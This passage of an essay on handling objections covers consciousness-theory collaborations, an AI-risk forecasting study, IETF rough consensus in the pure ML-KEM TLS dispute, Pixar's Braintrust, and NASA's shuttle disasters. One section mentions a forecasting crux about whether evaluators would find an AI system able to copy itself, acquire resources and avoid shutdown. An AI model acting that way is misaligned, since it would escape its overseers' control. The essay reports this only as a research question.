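| What happens while the image stays in view? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | The front responds briefly when the image appears and when it vanishes | Some activity at the back lasted, but the front responded almost only at the start |
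| Which areas synchronize? | Areas at the back, throughout | The front and specialized visual areas, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither theory |

GNWT's most serious failure was the missing response when the image vanished. In the main analysis, none of the 655 electrodes at the front of the brain showed the predicted pattern. The analysis could evidently detect the pattern, since it found it at ten electrodes elsewhere. IIT's most serious failure was the lack of lasting synchronization at the back of the brain. An exploratory measure found brief links with the front, as GNWT predicted, but the two sides had not agreed on that measure beforehand.

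IIT's supporters replied that the synchronization test was weak. Only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas it concerned, compared with 472 at the front of the brain, and the final analysis used a looser rule for choosing electrodes than the preregistered one. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge both points but report that a stricter selection gave similar results. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that GNWT's supporters also published their own reading of the data. The consortium declined to name a winner and left readers to weigh the evidence.

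Doctors place such electrodes for medical reasons, so the consortium could not simply have added more. But the two sides could have agreed on a minimum number, below which that part of the test would count for neither theory. As the paper points out, supporters of either theory can also protect it from an unfavorable result by changing its claim about where consciousness arises in the brain and keeping its mathematical or computational core, which the experiment did not test directly.

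An agreement between opponents also does not bind anyone else. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes the wider debate as acrimonious at times, with a particularly low point in 2023. That year, after the consortium announced its first results, more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling IIT pseudoscience. The opponents themselves have continued to work together. Supporters of both theories co-wrote *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which sets out tests in monkeys and mice.

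Opponents may also agree too easily on a test that matters little to either of them. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from another collaboration on consciousness, warns that looking for experiments on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to experiments that are peripheral to the theories. A failed prediction then does little to weaken a theory, because nobody held the prediction with much confidence.

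### Looking for a test of AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in 2024. Eleven of the 22 were worried and 11 were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

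The two groups read background material, argued online and held video calls in which they had to summarize each other's views. They looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates the most. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate probably had little to do with even the fall, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates cited governments' and the public's response to AI risk.

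One of the best questions was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A yes would make the sceptics more worried, and a no would reassure the worried group. On average, learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

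Part of the difficulty was that the groups wanted different evidence. The answers that would most change the worried group's views tended to be about research on making AI safe, while those that would most change the sceptics' views tended to be about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, and no single forecast was likely to change that. The study was small and recruited people because they disagreed strongly, so other groups might converge more. But its participants had far more time than most reviewers get, and by the end they could summarize each other's arguments well.

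They did not necessarily need to agree on the probability to agree on what to do. One participant thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, since both were much too high. The parachute's author and reviewer were in a similar position, because the same test made sense at both 10% and 70%.

The METR question could resolve as yes at any time but cannot resolve as no until the end of the decade. Philip Tetlock, who worked on the study, has since helped with a dispute that was easier to test. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes using AI models to organize two camps' claims and draft experiments. People overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, and the camps disagreed about whether they do so even more when the faces belong to a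 group that is a minority where the viewers live. Two experiments found that they do, and the camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged. The researchers did not compare the method with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, so the AI may have contributed little to the agreement. It surely helped that an experiment could answer the question.

### Objections nobody can test

If a team listens only to objections that come with a test, it will miss some real faults. A technician who has packed parachutes for 20 years may feel that one is wrong without knowing what to measure. A junior engineer may know what test to run but have no wind tunnel, and some faults can be tested conclusively only in flight.

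The team can deal with part of this by dividing the work differently. The objector names the step they doubt as precisely as possible, a colleague helps turn the doubt into a prediction, and the author, who has the equipment, runs the test. Sometimes the objector doesn't need a test. Katz never had to show that Wiles's step was false, because Wiles had to justify it.

When no test exists, the team can either fix the design or ignore the objection. With the earlier figures, it should fix the design if the objection has more than a 30% chance of being right, and otherwise carry on. An objection is no less likely to be right because it can't be tested, so a 20% chance that the parachute objection is right still means an expected loss of four weeks.

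The team can record such an objection without letting it block the work. The entry should list the step in doubt, the early sign that would support the objection, and the person who will look for that sign by a given date. The procedure used by Mellers and her co-authors handles disagreements that remain after the experiments in a similar way. Each side writes its own discussion in the joint article, at a length agreed beforehand, with a footnote on where to find anything that didn't fit.

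A record also lets the team consider small objections together. Suppose it holds 30 independent objections, each with a 5% chance of being right. Ignoring one delays the work by a week on average, while testing it and making any needed fix takes an average of 1.3 weeks, so testing one alone isn't worthwhile. Yet the chance that at least one is right is about 79%. If a one-week test could settle five of them, testing and fixing would take 2.5 weeks on average, compared with a five-week delay from ignoring all five.

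But a team can also use the record to get rid of awkward objections politely. The Genesis Red Team's recommendation about the parachute system was on file, and nobody acted on it. People whose entries go unanswered will probably stop writing them, as at least one person on the Starliner programme stopped speaking up. A review date is useful only if it falls while the team can still change something. After the comet probe launches, an early sign of stiff lines would come too late to replace them, so someone has to go through the open entries before launch and decide which risks to accept.

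## Closing objections without a vote or a veto

When a project team can't test an objection, its manager can decide what to do. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has no such manager. Its participants are volunteers, many of them from competing companies, and nobody has to use the standards they write. They can't easily vote either, because the IETF has no formal membership and therefore no list of voters. Requiring everyone to agree would let one stubborn person block any standard.

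In 1992 David Clark, one of the internet's early architects, told an IETF meeting that its participants reject "kings, presidents and voting" and believe in "rough consensus and running code". Rough consensus means a group must consider every objection but doesn't have to satisfy every objector. Running code means experience with working software should count for more than a theoretical design.

### From draft to standard

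A proposal usually goes through these steps:

1. An author posts a draft, which anyone may do.
2. A working group discusses whether to adopt it, and the group's chairs judge whether there is consensus.
3. The group revises the draft, mostly by email. The chairs then issue a "last call" for remaining objections.
4. The area director responsible for the group reviews the draft, and a second last call invites comments from the whole IETF.
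5. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which consists mainly of the area directors, ballots on the draft.
6. Editors prepare the text and publish it as an RFC, short for "request for comments".

Some RFCs are standards. Others are only informational, a difference that became important in the dispute described below.

### What the chair asks

In RFC 7282, *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014), Pete Resnick, then an area director, set out how a chair should handle objections. Suppose a working group must choose a format for the temperature readings that spacecraft send home. If the chair asks whether everyone is happy with format A, several engineers will object. If the chair then asks about format B, others will object. The group looks deadlocked, although most members might accept either format.

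Resnick recommends a different set of steps:

1. The chair asks whether anyone can't live with format A.
2. If someone can't, the chair asks why.
3. The group answers the reason. It may change the draft, persuade the objector, or explain why fixing the problem would cost more than it is worth.
4. The chair judges whether the group has really considered the objection. If so, the chair declares consensus, naming the objection and the answer.
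5. Anyone who thinks the chair has misjudged can say so, and can appeal.

An engineer might object that format B is simpler. The others might agree but reply that they already have working code for format A, and that an untested format could stop their systems from communicating. If the engineer can live with that answer, the group has full consensus, even if the engineer still prefers format B; otherwise, it has rough consensus.

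When the chair names the objection, the engineer can reply that the real problem was something else. The objector also gets a reason for the decision.

Chairs sometimes ask the people in a room to hum for or against a proposal. Resnick wants chairs to use the hum only to choose where the discussion should start. A show of hands would serve the same purpose, but people might mistake it for a vote.

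### A hundred against five

Under this procedure, a large majority can fail to produce consensus. In one of Resnick's examples, a few people object that a protocol will congest the network because it has no way of slowing down. Nobody answers them, and 100 people write that the document is ready. There is still no consensus, because those messages don't address the problem.

In the opposite example, a working group has about half a dozen active experts. One of them wants to replace a well-understood algorithm with a more elegant one that suits their hardware. The others reply that a new algorithm isn't worth the risk. That expert then recruits 100 people, mostly colleagues, to post messages of support. The chair asks each of them for new information, and none replies. Resnick thinks the chair can declare rough consensus for the old algorithm with about five people in favour and 100 against,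 although he says this is probably the hardest decision a chair could face.

A hundred people who repeat one argument give the group only one argument to answer. But a lack of objections is not useful consensus, Resnick says, if nobody objects because nobody cares about the draft.

### Giving in and trading objections

Resnick warns that people can stop arguing without resolving anything. An engineer who still thinks a design is seriously flawed may get tired of the argument and tell the others to do what they want. The chair may then record agreement even though the flaw is still there. For the same reason, an objection still needs an answer if the person who raised it disappears.

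Participants can also trade objections. Two engineers who each object to the other's proposal may agree to drop both objections and put both proposals in the standard, which leaves both problems unanswered. A chair can prevent this by keeping a list of objections and asking for an answer to each, even if no one is still pressing it.

### Criticism from Crocker and Hardie

When the IETF invited comments on Resnick's draft in October 2013, two experienced participants objected to parts of it. Dave Crocker admired the ideal but thought Resnick had presented it as established practice (Crocker (2013)). Earlier IETF guidelines said the group's dominant view should prevail, and in Crocker's experience chairs used hums almost entirely to find out whether one view was dominant. He also thought relying so heavily on the chair was fragile, because one person can easily misjudge whether an objection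 should hold up the work. He wanted the working group to make most of these judgements, with the chair as a fallback.

Ted Hardie thought Resnick's document should not become an RFC, because readers would treat it as dogma (Hardie, 2013). He also called the example of the 100 recruits a straw man, because Resnick had made them sales and marketing people with nothing to add. Hardie wrote that new voices often come from engineers who will be affected by the standard but don't normally attend the IETF. He thought a chair should ask how much an objection would affect the use of the standard, rather than whether the person raising it was new or had made a new point.

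The IETF published the document in June 2014 anyway. Crocker's review quotes much of the draft, so it is possible to see what changed.

| Critic | Criticism | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Crocker | The draft confuses an ideal with current practice | It admits that many current practices differ, and quotes the older guidelines |
| Crocker | Compromise on minor points helps a group make progress | It accepts compromise if the objector finds the result acceptable |
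| Crocker | Relying on the chair is fragile | The chair still decides, but a new sentence notes that the chair can be wrong and that anyone can appeal |
| Hardie | New objectors are often affected engineers | The salespeople remain, and the same rule now explicitly covers engineers |

Other reviewers may have asked for the same changes. But Hardie's main point about newcomers got little more than an acknowledgement. Resnick's rule still lets a chair set aside engineers who only repeat an answered objection, even if there are enough of them to suggest that many people will refuse to use the standard.

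### What may justify a blocking ballot

An area director who finds a serious problem in a draft can enter a "discuss" position on the steering group's ballot, which blocks approval until the director withdraws it. Other positions don't block approval. On a recent draft about encryption, for example, Jethanandani entered "no objection" and attached comments.

After Davies collected authors' complaints about unexplained blocking, the steering group published a list of acceptable and unacceptable reasons for blocking. The table gives the main examples.

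| May justify blocking | May not justify blocking |
|---|---|
| Engineers could not build the protocol from the text, or would build versions that don't work together | The director would have chosen differently from a well-informed working group |
| Wide use would damage the internet, for example through congestion | The director dislikes the style |
| The protocol has serious security holes | The draft could explain the motive for a feature better |
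| The IETF as a whole lacks consensus, or skipped a required step | The group has already dealt with the issue properly |

A director also may not block a draft on a suspicion and promise to explain it later, and should ask for more time instead. If the objection is valid, the director should say what would resolve it.

A director can still describe a preference as a security hole, but the author can ask which item on the list the objection falls under, and the other directors can judge the answer. The steering group's rules also provide for an alternative ballot if one director refuses to withdraw a blocking position, so that position is not quite a veto.

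### What running code adds

Two engineers can read the same sentence in a standard and build systems that don't work together. Suppose the format for temperature readings uses a two-byte number but doesn't specify which byte comes first. One team sends the high-order byte first and the other expects it last. Each team's software passes its own tests, but a reading of 20 degrees arrives as 5,120. A reviewer who makes the same assumption as the author will miss the gap, much as the Genesis engineers missed the undefined direction in their parachute requirement.

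RFC 2026, the IETF's 1996 rulebook, required at least two independent implementations, written from different code bases, to work together before a specification could reach the second of three levels of standard. This applied to every option in the specification, and the working group had to remove any option that failed. The rule gave groups an impartial way to remove features that someone had added to end an argument.

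But most standards never went beyond the first level, and in 2011 RFC 6410 merged the upper two. To advance, a specification still needs widespread use and two independent implementations that work together, but the working group no longer has to file a formal report on the tests. RFC 7942, from 2016, encourages authors to list known implementations in the draft itself, with details such as how much of the specification each covers. The chair can use the list during review to see which proposals people have tried to build. The editors remove it before publication because it would soon be out of date.

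Working code can show that a design is usable, but people may still disagree about whether it is wise. Crocker's example is SPF, a method of detecting forged email that stores its data in a general-purpose type of internet address record. Some participants argued that the IETF must not standardize this misuse of the records, however popular it had become. Crocker disagreed, but the argument showed that not everyone at the IETF thinks running code should settle such disputes.

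### The dispute over encryption without a backup

Transport Layer Security (TLS) protects most connections on the web. Since 2025, its working group at the IETF has argued over whether to publish a "pure" way of setting up keys that relies only on ML-KEM, one of NIST's post-quantum standards. Most people in the dispute prefer a hybrid of ML-KEM and an older method, and the pure version would be an additional option.

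| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1–15 April 2025 | The chairs ask whether to adopt the pure draft, then declare consensus to adopt it |
| 1 October 2025 | The steering group denies an appeal against the adoption |
| December 2025 | After the first last call, the chairs find no consensus to publish |
| February 2026 | The chairs hold a second last call |
| 19 July 2026 | After a third last call, the chairs declare rough consensus |
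| 30 July–13 August 2026 | The whole IETF is invited to comment |
| Early November 2026 | The draft is waiting for an editor |

Supporters argued that publication would not change the IETF's advice. Huitema (2026) pointed out in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* that the hybrid was becoming a recommended standard, while the pure version would be informational and carry no recommendation. Dukhovni added that publication would give people who chose the pure version a stable description of how to use it. Ivezic (2026) reported in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* that two other standards bodies, O-RAN and IEEE 802.11, supported publication, and that a third, 3GPP, wanted a stable text to refer to.

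Opponents saw no good reason to give up the second layer of protection. An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and read it later if someone breaks ML-KEM. The cryptographer Tanja Lange argued that readers would take any RFC as an endorsement. Lee (2026) wrote that the hybrid adds only 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing time.

Engineers had a more specific argument about size. Some network equipment drops a connection if its opening message doesn't fit in one packet. John Mattsson of Ericsson explained in the thread that the smallest pure version has an 800-byte key, which fits, while the main hybrid needs 1,216 bytes, which often doesn't. Lee's figure of 32 bytes is also correct, but it is the difference between versions built on the same size of ML-KEM. A hybrid based on the smallest size would need only 832 bytes and fit too.

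Mattsson had not realized in time that he would need that smaller hybrid. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had already shipped all three pure versions but not the hybrid, and he expected adding it to a long-term release would take several more years. "I can live with ML-KEM-512," he wrote, referring to the smallest pure version. In this case, giving weight to running code favoured the option that happened to exist over one that would probably have been safer and almost as small.

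### How the chairs handled the objections

The first last call followed Resnick's method closely. Salowey (2025), one of the chairs, reported that the largest group of participants wanted to publish the draft unchanged. A significant number wanted changes, and a few did not want it published at all. The chairs found no consensus and sent the draft back to the author to address the objections and include reasons for preferring a hybrid.

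Several objections then led to changes or were dropped. One participant, Muhammad Usama Sardar, said a later version had resolved his technical concerns. Another, Jacob Appelbaum, pointed out that the method reveals some of a computer's random numbers to the other side, so the author added a warning. The September version, Connolly (2026), *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3*, notes that a hybrid stays secure if one part fails, but leaves the choice to software developers. It also says that the lack of a recommendation means the IETF has not said whether the method is suitable.

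No rewording could satisfy people who did not want the document to exist. In July the chairs declared rough consensus and put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. An official at the European Commission asked how they had counted and weighed the responses. Salowey replied that the emails were public, that rough consensus has no fixed threshold, and that the chairs would not release any further analysis.

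Ivezic, who runs a consultancy on quantum security, thinks the decision was defensible but faults the chairs for publishing a fraction without explaining it. The chairs had reason to be cautious, since publishing a weight for each person would have started a new argument and made the process look even more like a vote. But they could have published a list of the main objections and the answer they accepted for each. By Resnick's standard, that list would have been better evidence of consensus than any fraction.

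The dispute also resembled his example of the 100 recruits. Lee asked readers of an outside mailing list to oppose the draft and told them that "the vote" closed on 8 July. In the discussion that followed, one participant said the chairs could ignore people who joined in July to register opposition. Another replied that he knew of no policy ranking participants in a forum open to all. A third accused both sides of trying to pack the vote. The chairs partly addressed Hardie's concern by counting outsiders with demonstrated expertise, but they didn't say how they had identified these people.

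### What the appeals achieved

An IETF participant who disagrees with a chair can appeal to the area director, then to the steering group, and then to the Internet Architecture Board. Each appeal must come within two months of the decision. Daniel Bernstein, whose count of broken encryption schemes appeared earlier, complained to the chairs on the day they adopted the draft. In June 2025 he took his complaint to the area directors, arguing that the chairs had erred in their procedure and in finding consensus (Bernstein (2025), *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft*).

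The responsible director refused to process the complaint, partly because Bernstein stated in it that he did not consent to the IETF posting modified versions of his text. The IESG (2025) upheld the refusal in October. It ruled that every contributor must grant the IETF certain rights, including the right to modify contributions, and gave Bernstein 14 days to resubmit. It agreed with him that using a filtered email account was no reason to reject a complaint. It did not rule on whether the group had reached consensus, a question he had first raised nearly six months earlier.

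Bernstein regarded the statement as a reminder of rights he already had. The steering group replied that he could have clarified it in June, when the director asked him to. Both sides could have saved time by separating the technical complaint from the argument over copyright. The director might have answered the complaint and left the copyright argument open, since the steering group thought he would have been entitled to disregard the disputed statement.

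After a second appeal, the area director did review the adoption and agreed with the chairs. Further appeals went to the Internet Architecture Board, which denied the most recent one on 30 June 2026. None of the appeals stopped work on the draft, so they did not act as vetoes. But because work continued, a successful appeal might have come after people had spent months on a document the group should not have adopted.

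### The cost in time

The pure draft took 474 days to go from the call for adoption to the declaration of rough consensus. Almost eight months of that came after the first last call had closed. The draft was still unpublished in early November 2026, over 19 months after the call for adoption. The hybrid draft was also contentious, and the IESG noted when approving it that participants could not agree on which versions to recommend, but it became an RFC in August.

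McQuistin and colleagues examined the IETF's records in 2021 and found that the time its documents took to go from first draft to publication had increased considerably since 2001. Protocols have also become more complex, so objections probably account for only part of the increase.

The delay had some benefits, because the draft gained a warning about random numbers and a clearer statement of what the IETF was not recommending. It also did less harm than its length suggests, because software with the pure versions was already available and anyone who wanted the hybrid could use it. The same eight months would do much more harm to a group that can't start work until the argument ends.

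## Separating critics from the person who decides

A team that can't wait for an argument to end can let one person hear the objections and make the decision. The critics then need to know whether they are only giving advice or can stop the work. The animation studio Pixar gives its critics no power over a film. NASA lost two space shuttles after managers set aside engineers' doubts or never heard them, and it has since given some of its critics their own authority.

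### How Pixar's Braintrust works

The Braintrust is a group of Pixar filmmakers who watch an unfinished film and tell its director what is wrong with it. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Ed Catmull, the studio's president for many years. *How Pixar Fosters Collective Creativity* (Catmull, 2008) describes the group as the studio's creative chief, John Lasseter, and eight directors. A film's director and producer called the group together when they wanted help, and it discussed the current version for two hours. In a later account, *Inside the Pixar Braintrust* (Catmull and Wallace, 2014), the group meets every few months to assess each film, and writers and heads of story also take part.

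About 20 people sat at the table and 15 more along the walls for one session on the film that became *Inside Out*. After watching a ten-minute preview, most of them thought an argument between two characters about why some memories fade was too slight to carry the film's ideas. Andrew Stanton told the director, Pete Docter, to spend more time settling the rules of his imagined world. Afterwards the producer reduced the comments to a short list of the worst problems and the best scenes, and asked Docter what he wanted to "blow up" and what he loved.

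Film-makers call such a comment a note. Catmull wants notes to identify the cause of a problem without demanding a particular fix, because he expects the director's team to find a better one. During work on *Toy Story 3*, Stanton said he didn't believe that a heroic speech would turn the other toys against the villain, and the screenwriter worked out a different reason for them to rebel. Some notes do contain a fix. Brad Bird told Stanton that the audience of *WALL-E* was waiting for the robot EVE to save WALL-E, but in the script he saved her. Stanton was free to refuse the note, but he wrote a new ending.

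A NASA manager has to answer each request from a review board, but a Pixar director can ignore a reviewer's note without giving a reason. If the problem remains at the next screening, the reviewers can raise it again.

### Why the group can't give orders

Catmull thinks directors would arrive ready to defend their films if the group could impose changes. In his talk *Inside the Braintrust* (Stanford eCorner, 2014), he says the rule against imposing changes applied even to Lasseter, Steve Jobs, who owned the studio, and himself. A director who still makes the final decision loses little by admitting that a scene doesn't work. The critics can also be blunter, since they aren't forcing a colleague to do anything.

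Pixar learned this partly from the failure of similar groups it set up to review technical work. Catmull eventually decided that the studio had given them too much authority. He reports that the sessions improved dramatically once everyone understood that they were just colleagues giving each other feedback. This is the closest thing to an experiment in his accounts, but he gives no figures and judged the result himself.

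The rest of the evidence comes from one successful studio, described by the man who ran it. Pixar had very talented directors and spent four or five years on each film, so we can't tell from its hits how much the Braintrust contributed. In the Stanford eCorner talk, Catmull admits that sessions occasionally break down and that he may be wrong about why the studio succeeded. He points to Disney Animation, which he and Lasseter took over in 2006 and revived with largely the same staff. But they changed almost everything there, so no one can credit the recovery to one kind of meeting.

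The Braintrust may also have had more power than its rules gave it. Before a film went ahead, its director had to convince Lasseter and other senior film-makers that the idea could work. A director who would need Lasseter's support for the next film might have found it hard to treat his notes as only advice.

### Programme directors who overrule reviewers

ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds energy research, provides better data on what happens when reviewers can only advise. Its programme directors are technical experts who serve three-year terms. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the law lets them recommend projects at their own discretion instead of following reviewers' scores. Outside experts score each proposal from 1 to 5 on criteria such as technical merit, and applicants can reply. The programme director then makes a recommendation, which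 the head of the agency nearly always accepts.

Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which the agency selected 31%. They ranked the proposals in each programme by average score and found that 55% of the 165 completed projects would not have been funded on scores alone. That share would have been closer to 69% if the directors had ignored the scores entirely, so the directors gave the scores some weight.

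Directors tended to prefer proposals that divided the reviewers over others with the same average score. A high score from one reviewer improved a proposal's chances, but a low score from another made no clear difference. Directors also favoured proposals that reviewers described as "creative" over others with the same average.

The projects that would have missed the cut did about as well as the rest. Three quarters of all projects led to at least one publication, patent application or sign of commercial progress, such as private funding. The estimated rate was 4 percentage points higher for the low-scoring projects, but with so few projects the true difference could plausibly range from 10 points lower to 18 points higher. Of the study's 15 main comparisons, two went against low-scoring projects at the 10% significance level, and chance alone would produce one or two differences at that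 level.

The study shows that a decision-maker who is free to depart from reviewers' scores may do so often, with no obvious loss in early results. It doesn't show that the directors chose better than the scores would have, because nobody knows what the rejected high-scoring projects would have achieved, and the changes the agency hopes for in the energy system will take decades. Another limitation is that Kearney works for an investment firm that backs some of the companies ARPA-E funded. Unlike Pixar's directors, ARPA-E's applicants don't make the final decision, so the study can't show whether keeping the decision makes authors less defensive.

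ARPA-E can back a proposal that some reviewers dislike because a failure costs a limited amount, while a success could be worth far more. Finished projects received $2.4 million each on average. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018), whose co-authors include Goldstein and Kearney, presents this way of funding as suited to research on young technologies for a practical mission, rather than to research in general.

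### Criticism while people are producing ideas

The usual rule for brainstorming bans criticism altogether, which goes further than taking power away from critics. Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues tested that rule on students in California and Paris in *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity* (2004). Groups of five had 20 minutes to think of ways to reduce local traffic congestion, while one member wrote down the ideas. The table shows the average number of ideas per group.

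| Instructions | United States | France |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest as many good solutions as you can | 19.8 | 15.5 |
| The same, with encouragement to speak freely but not criticize | 23.7 | 18.3 |
| The same, with encouragement to speak freely, debate and criticize | 24.8 | 21.0 |

In both countries, groups told to debate produced significantly more ideas than groups given no special instructions. They also produced more than groups told not to criticize, but that difference wasn't significant in either country alone. It became significant only when the researchers combined the countries and included ideas that people wrote down alone afterwards. The results are good evidence that inviting criticism doesn't have to reduce the number of ideas, but they don't show that it makes the ideas better, because the researchers didn't rate their quality.

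A Dutch experiment with 45 student teams suggests the opposite. RSM Insight (2014) reports that the teams that suspended group debate produced 53% more ideas, although the effect on original ideas was much weaker. Suspending debate also means people don't have to wait their turn to speak, so the gain may have had little to do with criticism.

*Cooperative Criticism* (Curhan, Labuzova and Mehta, 2021) argues that criticism helps when people are cooperating and does harm when they are competing. The researchers asked groups for ideas about a construction project near the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Some groups only had to list ideas, while others also had to choose the most promising one. Walsh reports in *Should we allow criticism while brainstorming?* that in the groups that only made lists, encouraging criticism raised the number of ideas by 16%, and outside raters found the ideas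 17% more creative. In the groups that also had to choose, encouraging criticism lowered the number of ideas by 16% and their creativity rating by 23%.

This fits Catmull's explanation, since people have more reason to defend an idea when the group criticizing it will also choose. A team could criticize ideas in one meeting and choose among them in another, or leave the choice to someone else. The experiment didn't test either arrangement, but both are easy to try.

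### Warnings before Challenger and Columbia

On 27 January 1986, the day before the space shuttle Challenger was due to launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). They feared that the rubber O-rings in the rockets' joints would not seal properly in the cold. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). NASA's managers at Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, disputed the recommendation. Thiokol's managers left the conference call to talk privately, then overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

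The officials who made the final decision didn't know that Thiokol had first advised against launching, or that its engineers still objected. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident thought they were highly unlikely to have launched if they had known all the facts. Stanley Reinartz, Marshall's shuttle project manager, testified that he had decided not to pass the matter up. Marshall's director said the "reporting chain" didn't require him to pass it up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. After an earlier call that day, Reinartz thought Thiokol was only raising questions, but his deputy, who was on the same call, thought it was recommending a delay.

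Engineers had worried about the O-rings long before the conference call on 27 January. In July 1985, after a seal had eroded in flight, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, could waive this constraint himself, and he did so for six flights in a row. The commission found that senior officials knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers, and that nobody invited a safety representative to the call. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had only two employees working on safety and quality, each for less than a quarter of their time.

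Thiokol could have stopped the launch, because a senior Marshall engineer had said on the call that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. But Thiokol depended on NASA for business, and the engineers who had studied the seals had no vote when its managers reconsidered. Allan McDonald, the company's representative at the launch site, had asked that afternoon for "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

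In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers wanted images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them, partly because the requests had not come through official channels. Managers also wanted proof that the shuttle was in danger before asking for images, but the engineers needed the images to provide that proof. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. NASA had created a separate safety office after the Challenger disaster, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the people checking the shuttle's safety still depended on the shuttle programme for funding.

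### Technical authority and formal dissent

The board recommended a technical authority that would control technical requirements and every exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA's rules now provide for technical authorities in engineering, safety and health. They report through a separate chain to NASA's administrator, and the projects they oversee don't pay for them. The comet probe's manager would need one of these authorities to agree before launching without a required parachute test, whereas in 1986 Mulloy could waive the launch constraint on his own.

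Anyone on a NASA project who disagrees with a decision can also raise a formal dissent. Suppose an engineer thinks it is unsafe to skip the parachute test:

1. The engineer and the manager write down the facts they agree on, both positions with reasons, and what each recommends.
2. They present the document to the next level of management and technical authority.
3. If the engineer still disagrees after hearing the answer, the engineer can appeal to higher levels, and finally to the administrator.
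4. The project keeps the dissent and the decision in its records.

After a formal dissent, the project manager may continue the work at risk while the appeal goes on, as long as higher officials know. This is reasonable while engineers are drawing or building something they can change later, but it would make little sense to launch the probe before anyone has answered the appeal.

NASA's leaders can still overrule their independent critics. In June 2006, the chief engineer and the head of safety recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until NASA had redesigned some of the foam on its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. The two men left their objections on record but didn't fight the decision, because the crew could take shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, though one safe flight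 can't show that Griffin judged the risk correctly. Unlike the officials who launched Challenger, he had heard the objection and took responsibility for rejecting it.

People may also stop using the procedure. NASA already had technical authorities and a formal dissent process when Starliner flew in 2024, yet at least one person on that programme had given up raising concerns.

### When critics need the power to stop work

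Critics should usually only advise when a bad choice is easy to undo. When nobody can undo it, someone independent of the project should be able to stop the project. For example, the two invented evaluators from the first section each approve 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. If one of them decides alone on 1,000 projects, of which 900 are good, 720 good projects and 30 bad ones go ahead. If the other can stop projects too, 576 good ones and 9 bad ones go ahead.

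The power to stop projects therefore prevents 21 bad ones but also 144 good ones. It is worthwhile only if a bad project does more than about seven times as much harm as a good one does good (144 ÷ 21 ≈ 6.9). A weak scene in an early version of a film is far below that threshold because it only requires some redrawing, while the loss of a crew is far above it. The threshold is higher if the person who decides can reliably tell sound objections from mistaken ones, because advice alone will then stop many of the bad projects.

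*Toy Story 2* is an exception to this rule. Pixar gave the film to people who had never led a production, because its experienced film-makers were busy with *A Bug's Life*. A film's story is easy to change in its early stages, so under the rule, critics would advise the directors and leave the decisions to them. But the early versions weren't improving, and Catmull writes that the directors and producers weren't working well together. When *A Bug's Life* was finished, the experienced team took over, with eight months left to do a job that would have been hard to finish in 18. The film was a success, but Pixar had to shut down its other productions, and many employees developed repetitive stress injuries.

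Advice is of little use to an author who can't act on it, and a choice that is easy to undo in the first year may be very hard to undo in the last. Someone therefore needs the power to replace the author, even when the critics can only advise. At Pixar, the studio's management had that power. To keep authors from feeling that their job is at stake in every review, managers could set a date in advance for deciding whether the author should continue, early enough for a new team to finish the work.

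## Which of these practices fit alignment research

Most ways of organizing criticism depend on conditions that alignment research only sometimes meets. People can attack an encryption scheme in public because everyone recognizes a break and the scheme stays fixed while they work. Pairing an objection with a test saves time only if the test is quick to run. Code review is quick when the work divides into parts that reviewers can understand separately. A registered report needs critics with no stake in the result, and NASA's reviews need an official who answers for the decision to launch. A premortem needs almost none of these conditions, so any team can hold one.

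The table shows how far four kinds of alignment work meet these conditions. In training experiments, researchers change how a model learns and measure what happens. Interpretability researchers try to read a model's internal workings. Theorists look for methods that would work in principle, usually without running anything. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The entries are judgements about typical projects, and individual projects may do better or worse.

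| Condition | Training experiments | Interpretability | Theory | Safety cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
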